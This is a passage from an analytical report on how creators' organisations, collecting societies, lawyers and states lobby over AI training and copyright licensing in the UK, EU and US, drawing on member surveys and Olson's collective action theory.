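| Would you expect to be able to opt out of a licensing scheme? | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Would you support the proposed licence for using works as AI prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
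| Would you support the proposed licence for AI training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

The gap between 81% and 48% probably comes from the wording. The question that got 81% asked writers to imagine that ALCS had already secured the money and that individual deals were not viable. The question that got 48% asked whether they would be "happy to support" a training licence that ALCS described on its website. A writer who would rather nobody trained AI on her books, but expects it to happen anyway, could honestly say she would take the money but not support the licence.

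ALCS surveyed its members partly to find out what they thought of the two proposed licences, but their answers appear only in the data tables at the back. The executive summary instead gives the 81% figure, which ALCS (2025) described in its annual review as the share of "our members" who support collective licensing for AI. Newspapers had already repeated the figure by then, as in The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice of the AI* (2025), which reported the launch announcement for the British licence. ALCS published all the data and invited other writers' groups to analyse it, so it wasn't hiding anything. But it was developing a licence, and it highlighted the figure that made the licence look most popular.

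Writers seem to trust the society. When asked to choose between ALCS and their publisher to manage AI licensing, 81% chose ALCS and 4% chose their publisher. The question did not include the options of licensing alone or not licensing at all. The Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi) also pointed out that people who answer a survey from a body that collects licence fees are likely to be interested in those fees.

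A survey by Clementine Collett, a university researcher with no licences to sell, provides a check. Between February and May 2025, she questioned 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 48% of the novelists wanted a union or society to handle AI licensing, the most popular choice but well short of 81%. Of all respondents, 86% preferred an opt-in rule, under which developers would have to ask first and pay. Among the novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out if the law let developers train on anything whose owner had not opted out.

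American authors are more reluctant to sell. The Authors Guild surveyed more than 2,400 in a follow-up to a survey it published in May 2023. Some 38% would license their books for training if they could control whether the AI used them in its answers and received extra money when it did. Another 33% would refuse even then, and 29% didn't know. If the company could not block significant use of the book or certain prompts, such as requests to mimic the author, 78% would refuse. For many of these authors, then, limits on what the system may do come before the price. The Guild gives no response rate. The number of replies is about a seventh of the 17,000 members the Authors Guild (2025) reports, though some respondents may not have been members.

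The near-unanimous figures are less informative because each combines several demands in one answer. In the Guild's survey, 96% said that developers should need authors' consent and should pay them. Wiggin's *AI Licences* reports a Society of Authors poll in which 97% of responding members did not consent to the use of their work without permission, credit or payment. Anyone who cared about only one of those three would still agree. ALCS kept the questions separate but never asked which mattered most, and did not offer a ban as an answer. One writer volunteered that the right to refuse was "more important to me than payment", and another wanted the models banned.

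The Guild seeks a larger share for authors than many of its survey respondents did. It campaigns for authors to get 75% to 85% of the money from most AI licences. Among respondents, 47% thought an equal split would be reasonable if the publisher held the training right, and 22% wanted some other division, most often 90% for the author. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the Guild believes publishers seldom hold that right. But an organisation that represents only authors can ask for a larger author share than one that authors and publishers own together.

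### The British fight over an exception

In December 2024 the British government consulted on changing copyright law for AI. It preferred an exception that would let developers copy works for training unless the owner opted out. The consultation received 11,520 responses in ten weeks. About 88% wanted to require a licence for all training, 7% wanted no change and 3% chose the government's proposal, according to Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*.

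The consultation shows how well groups organised, but it is poor evidence of public opinion. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many responses repeated or built on template letters from interested organisations or individuals. A template lets people respond in a few minutes, which is one way round Olson's collective action problem. Individual artists found other easy ways to join in. A thousand musicians put their names to a silent album, and nearly 10,000 writers put theirs to *Don't Steal This Book*, which contains only the list of names.

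The organisations all opposed the exception and wanted developers to be made to disclose their training data. They agreed less about who should be paid and who should be asked for permission.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| BPI | Record labels | Direct licences, since collective ones earn a fraction as much |
| PRS for Music and PPL | Collecting societies for songs and recordings | Voluntary licensing, without legislation |
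| News Media Association | News publishers | A register of the bots that copy websites, and faster enforcement |
| Society of Authors | Writers, illustrators and translators | Payment for past copying, disclosure and regulation |
| Association of Photographers | Mostly freelance photographers | Consent, payment for past copying, then collective licences |
| Council of Music Makers | Musicians' organisations | Each creator's explicit consent, whatever an old contract says |
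| Musicians' Union | Performing musicians | A right to fair payment |

The last two demands are aimed at record labels as much as at AI companies. The Council of Music Makers wanted consent that was "explicit, specific and meaningful", so that a label could not rely on general terms in an old contract. The Musicians' Union suggested equitable remuneration, which the law already guarantees performers when a station broadcasts their recording, even though they cannot forbid the broadcast. Either rule would give musicians some of what *Le Monde*'s journalists get under French law.

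UK Music is probably the clearest British example of a coalition narrowing its demands. Its members include the BPI, PRS, PPL and the Musicians' Union. Its response called voluntary, market-driven licensing "a proven model", a phrase PPL's response also used. The union's request for a guaranteed payment does not fit that position, because it would limit what labels and performers could agree between themselves. An umbrella body has to find words that all its members can accept, and the labels and societies had more to lose from intervention.

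However, the societies' position does not fit a crude version of Olson's argument. PRS and PPL did not ask for compulsory licensing, even though it would bring them fees that a voluntary scheme may never earn. Their members want to be able to refuse to license their work, and labels expect to earn more from direct deals. ALCS similarly says in its position paper that any market must rest on choice rather than compulsion.

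Peers and MPs fought over the issue as a data bill went back and forth between the two Houses of Parliament. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes the compromise, which required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. In the report, the government dropped the copyright exception as its preferred option, promised to help develop best practice on disclosure, and declined to intervene in the licensing market.

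The shared demand therefore won, at least for now, but most of the other demands did not. Labels and large publishers could keep making private deals under the existing law. Musicians did not get a right to be asked or paid, although the government recognised that the benefits of licensing might not reach individual creators. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) had devoted a section to this problem in a report that favoured an AI industry based on licensing.

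The campaign was not solely responsible. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the proposal because they thought it was stricter than the rules abroad, so the government had almost no allies. The government also admitted it had little evidence that an exception would bring much investment to Britain.

Payment did not break up the coalition. The week before the coalition's leaders gave evidence to the Lords in November 2025, Universal settled with the AI music company Udio, and Getty Images licensed its pictures to Perplexity, an AI search company. Tom Kiehl, the head of UK Music, cited the Universal deal as a sign that a market was developing, and said it needed more disclosure to grow. The deals gave the campaign an argument against an exception, because there is less reason to excuse developers from buying something that others are already buying. But Isabelle Doran of the Association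 of Photographers said that neither individual photographers nor her association had taken part in negotiating the Getty deal.

### The European Parliament asks for licences

On 10 March 2026, eight days before the British report, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the same subject by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution cannot change the law by itself, but it is a way for Parliament to tell the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, what Parliament wants. According to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), members found current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers.

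The European Parliament urged the Commission to introduce new licensing rules, including voluntary collective agreements for each sector that would cover individual creators and small businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament*. ECSA (2026), an alliance of composers and songwriters, welcomed the vote, singling out the call for a licensing market that pays creators fairly and stressing that such a market would depend on transparency. *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a summary by the collecting society SACEM Luxembourg, lists among its main findings that collective management offers an efficient and balanced framework.

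British societies told their government to stay out of licensing, while a society in Luxembourg welcomed a call for legislation. The difference makes sense given existing law. British copyright owners say the law already requires consent for commercial training, so a new law could only weaken their position. The EU has allowed commercial text and data mining since 2019 unless the owner opts out, so owners there need a new law to improve their position. In both places the societies took the stance most likely to produce licences. Composers also have an interest in licences, so this is weak evidence of capture.

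The European resolution is also closer to what a collecting society would want than to what the novelists in Cambridge's survey said. A voluntary collective agreement gives writers a way to sell, but it protects those who never want to sell only if the opt-out works and developers respect it.

### Illinois cuts its damages

The Illinois biometric law has probably done more than any other American statute to give lawyers a continuing interest in AI harms. They earned $97.5 million in the Facebook case alone. The legislature still cut the law's damages in 2024, so large fees did not make lawyers an unbeatable lobby even in Illinois.

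The year before, the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that a company broke the law every time it scanned someone without consent, not just the first time. The case concerned White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay slips. The company estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that legislators look at the problem, and the resulting amendment treats repeated scans of one person as a single violation.

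Before the amendment, a worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could in theory have claimed $500,000, at $1,000 per negligent violation. Now she can claim $1,000. If 100 workers at the same firm sue together, their claim falls from $50 million to $100,000. A lawyer who takes a third of the smaller sum gets about $33,000, which pays for 60 hours at $550 an hour. Settlements never came near the higher figure, but the threat of it made small employers worth suing.

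Large AI cases lose much less under the amendment, which kept the right to sue and the fixed awards. The 6.9 million Facebook users would still have had a claim for at least $6.9 billion. A company that scrapes each person's face once also gains little from a rule about repeated scans. The employers had a more urgent interest than the lawyers, because a single judgment could have ruined them. Workers with a few hundred dollars at stake had no reason to organise. By Olson's argument, the side with the most concentrated interest wins, and here that was the defendants.

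### Federal law against state law

Attorneys general and class-action lawyers both depend on state law, so both stand to lose if Congress preempts (overrides) it. Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta under its own statute, and its contingency contracts gave private firms a financial stake in enforcing state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to oppose it. That July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

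Lawyers' fees can't explain the Senate vote to remove the ban, because many of the senators who supported removal usually want to make suing companies harder. States also resist losing powers in fields where they collect no money. The attorneys general have an interest in the outcome, but so do residents whose only protection against a chatbot or scoring system is a state law.

President Trump returned to the idea with a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single federal framework. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the proposal treated training on copyrighted works as fair use but left the question to the courts, and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing to compensate creators.

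That combination could split the coalition, whatever its purpose. An organisation that mainly wants licence fees might accept a federal law that promoted licensing, even if it also stopped states from protecting tenants or children. There is no evidence that a creators' group has made such a trade. But copyright owners' interests can differ from those of other people harmed by AI, because copyright is already federal law and preemption would do copyright owners little harm.

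Some liability bills in Congress have kept these interests together. In July 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make AI companies liable for training on copyrighted works or personal data without explicit consent. Both authors and people whose records a company had scraped could have used it. The bill was still a proposal when Jurcys and Fenwick reviewed the field in April 2026.

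Hawley also joined Democrat Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue the companies that make them. That month, Megan Garcia and other parents told a Senate subcommittee about their children's deaths. The parents had no steady income from such cases and represented few people, but each had suffered an enormous loss. Olson's argument allows for this, since someone with a great deal at stake may act without waiting for others. People are less likely to do so when a harm affects each of them only a little.

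Thomas Malone and Frank Pasquale, two American professors, expect copyright lawsuits to produce a lobby. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (2026), they propose a new right for creators to control whether AI systems learn from their work, and say it already has a constituency among plaintiffs and creators' groups. Specialist brokers or a clearing house would sell the licences. Creators would have to opt in to be protected, so the authors who never registered their books might miss out again. But the proposal also includes compulsory audits of training data and rewards for whistleblowers, which could help people with no copyright claim.

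### Campaigns without a payment

The ACLU's suit against Clearview and Public Citizen's objection to the later class settlement were about what the company does with people's faces, not about a larger payment. Both organisations rely largely on donors who expect nothing in return. Olson admitted that his theory did not fit such groups well. The two organisations are evidence that a campaign can last without a payment route.

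Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan coalition of states called the Clearview settlement unfair because it did not stop the company from using class members' faces in its business. The states did not ask for a share of the money. They argued that, at the very least, everyone in the country should be able to opt out. Police are among Clearview's remaining customers, so the states were asking for limits on a product that police forces like their own can buy. States can evidently seek changes in a company's conduct even if they have sued for penalties in other cases. The appeals court later rejected the settlement on other grounds.

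Organised groups also benefit people who never joined them. The British exception would have applied to every copyright owner, so its defeat protects photographers outside the association as well as its 3,000 members. Disclosure rules would help people who worry about their personal data. The benefit is uneven, though, because a right to refuse is worth a great deal to Universal, while a photographer with 11,000 pictures online would struggle to find out who had copied them.

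Winning money doesn't seem to have narrowed what the Anthropic plaintiffs want. In July 2026, after the judge approved the settlement but before the first payments, Andrea Bartz told Veltman that authors needed an international treaty on AI, like a nuclear non-proliferation agreement. In the same report, the Authors Guild's policy director talked about licensing, which the Guild also promotes through its partnership with a licensing platform. Two speakers are too few to generalise from, but Olson's argument predicts this difference between an individual campaigner and an organisation that offers a service.

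Licensing has least to offer the people whose work AI replaces. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, which covers a joint campaign by British creators' organisations, reports that 43% of literary translators said AI had reduced their earnings. Anna Ganley, who runs the Society of Authors, told the Lords that publishers now ask translators to correct a machine's draft for less than they used to pay for a translation. She put the average loss at about £9,262 per creator. That figure probably overstates the typical loss, because it comes from creators' own reports and people who have lost work have more reason to answer. But it is more than 500 times the £17 that a £10 million licence might pay each writer.
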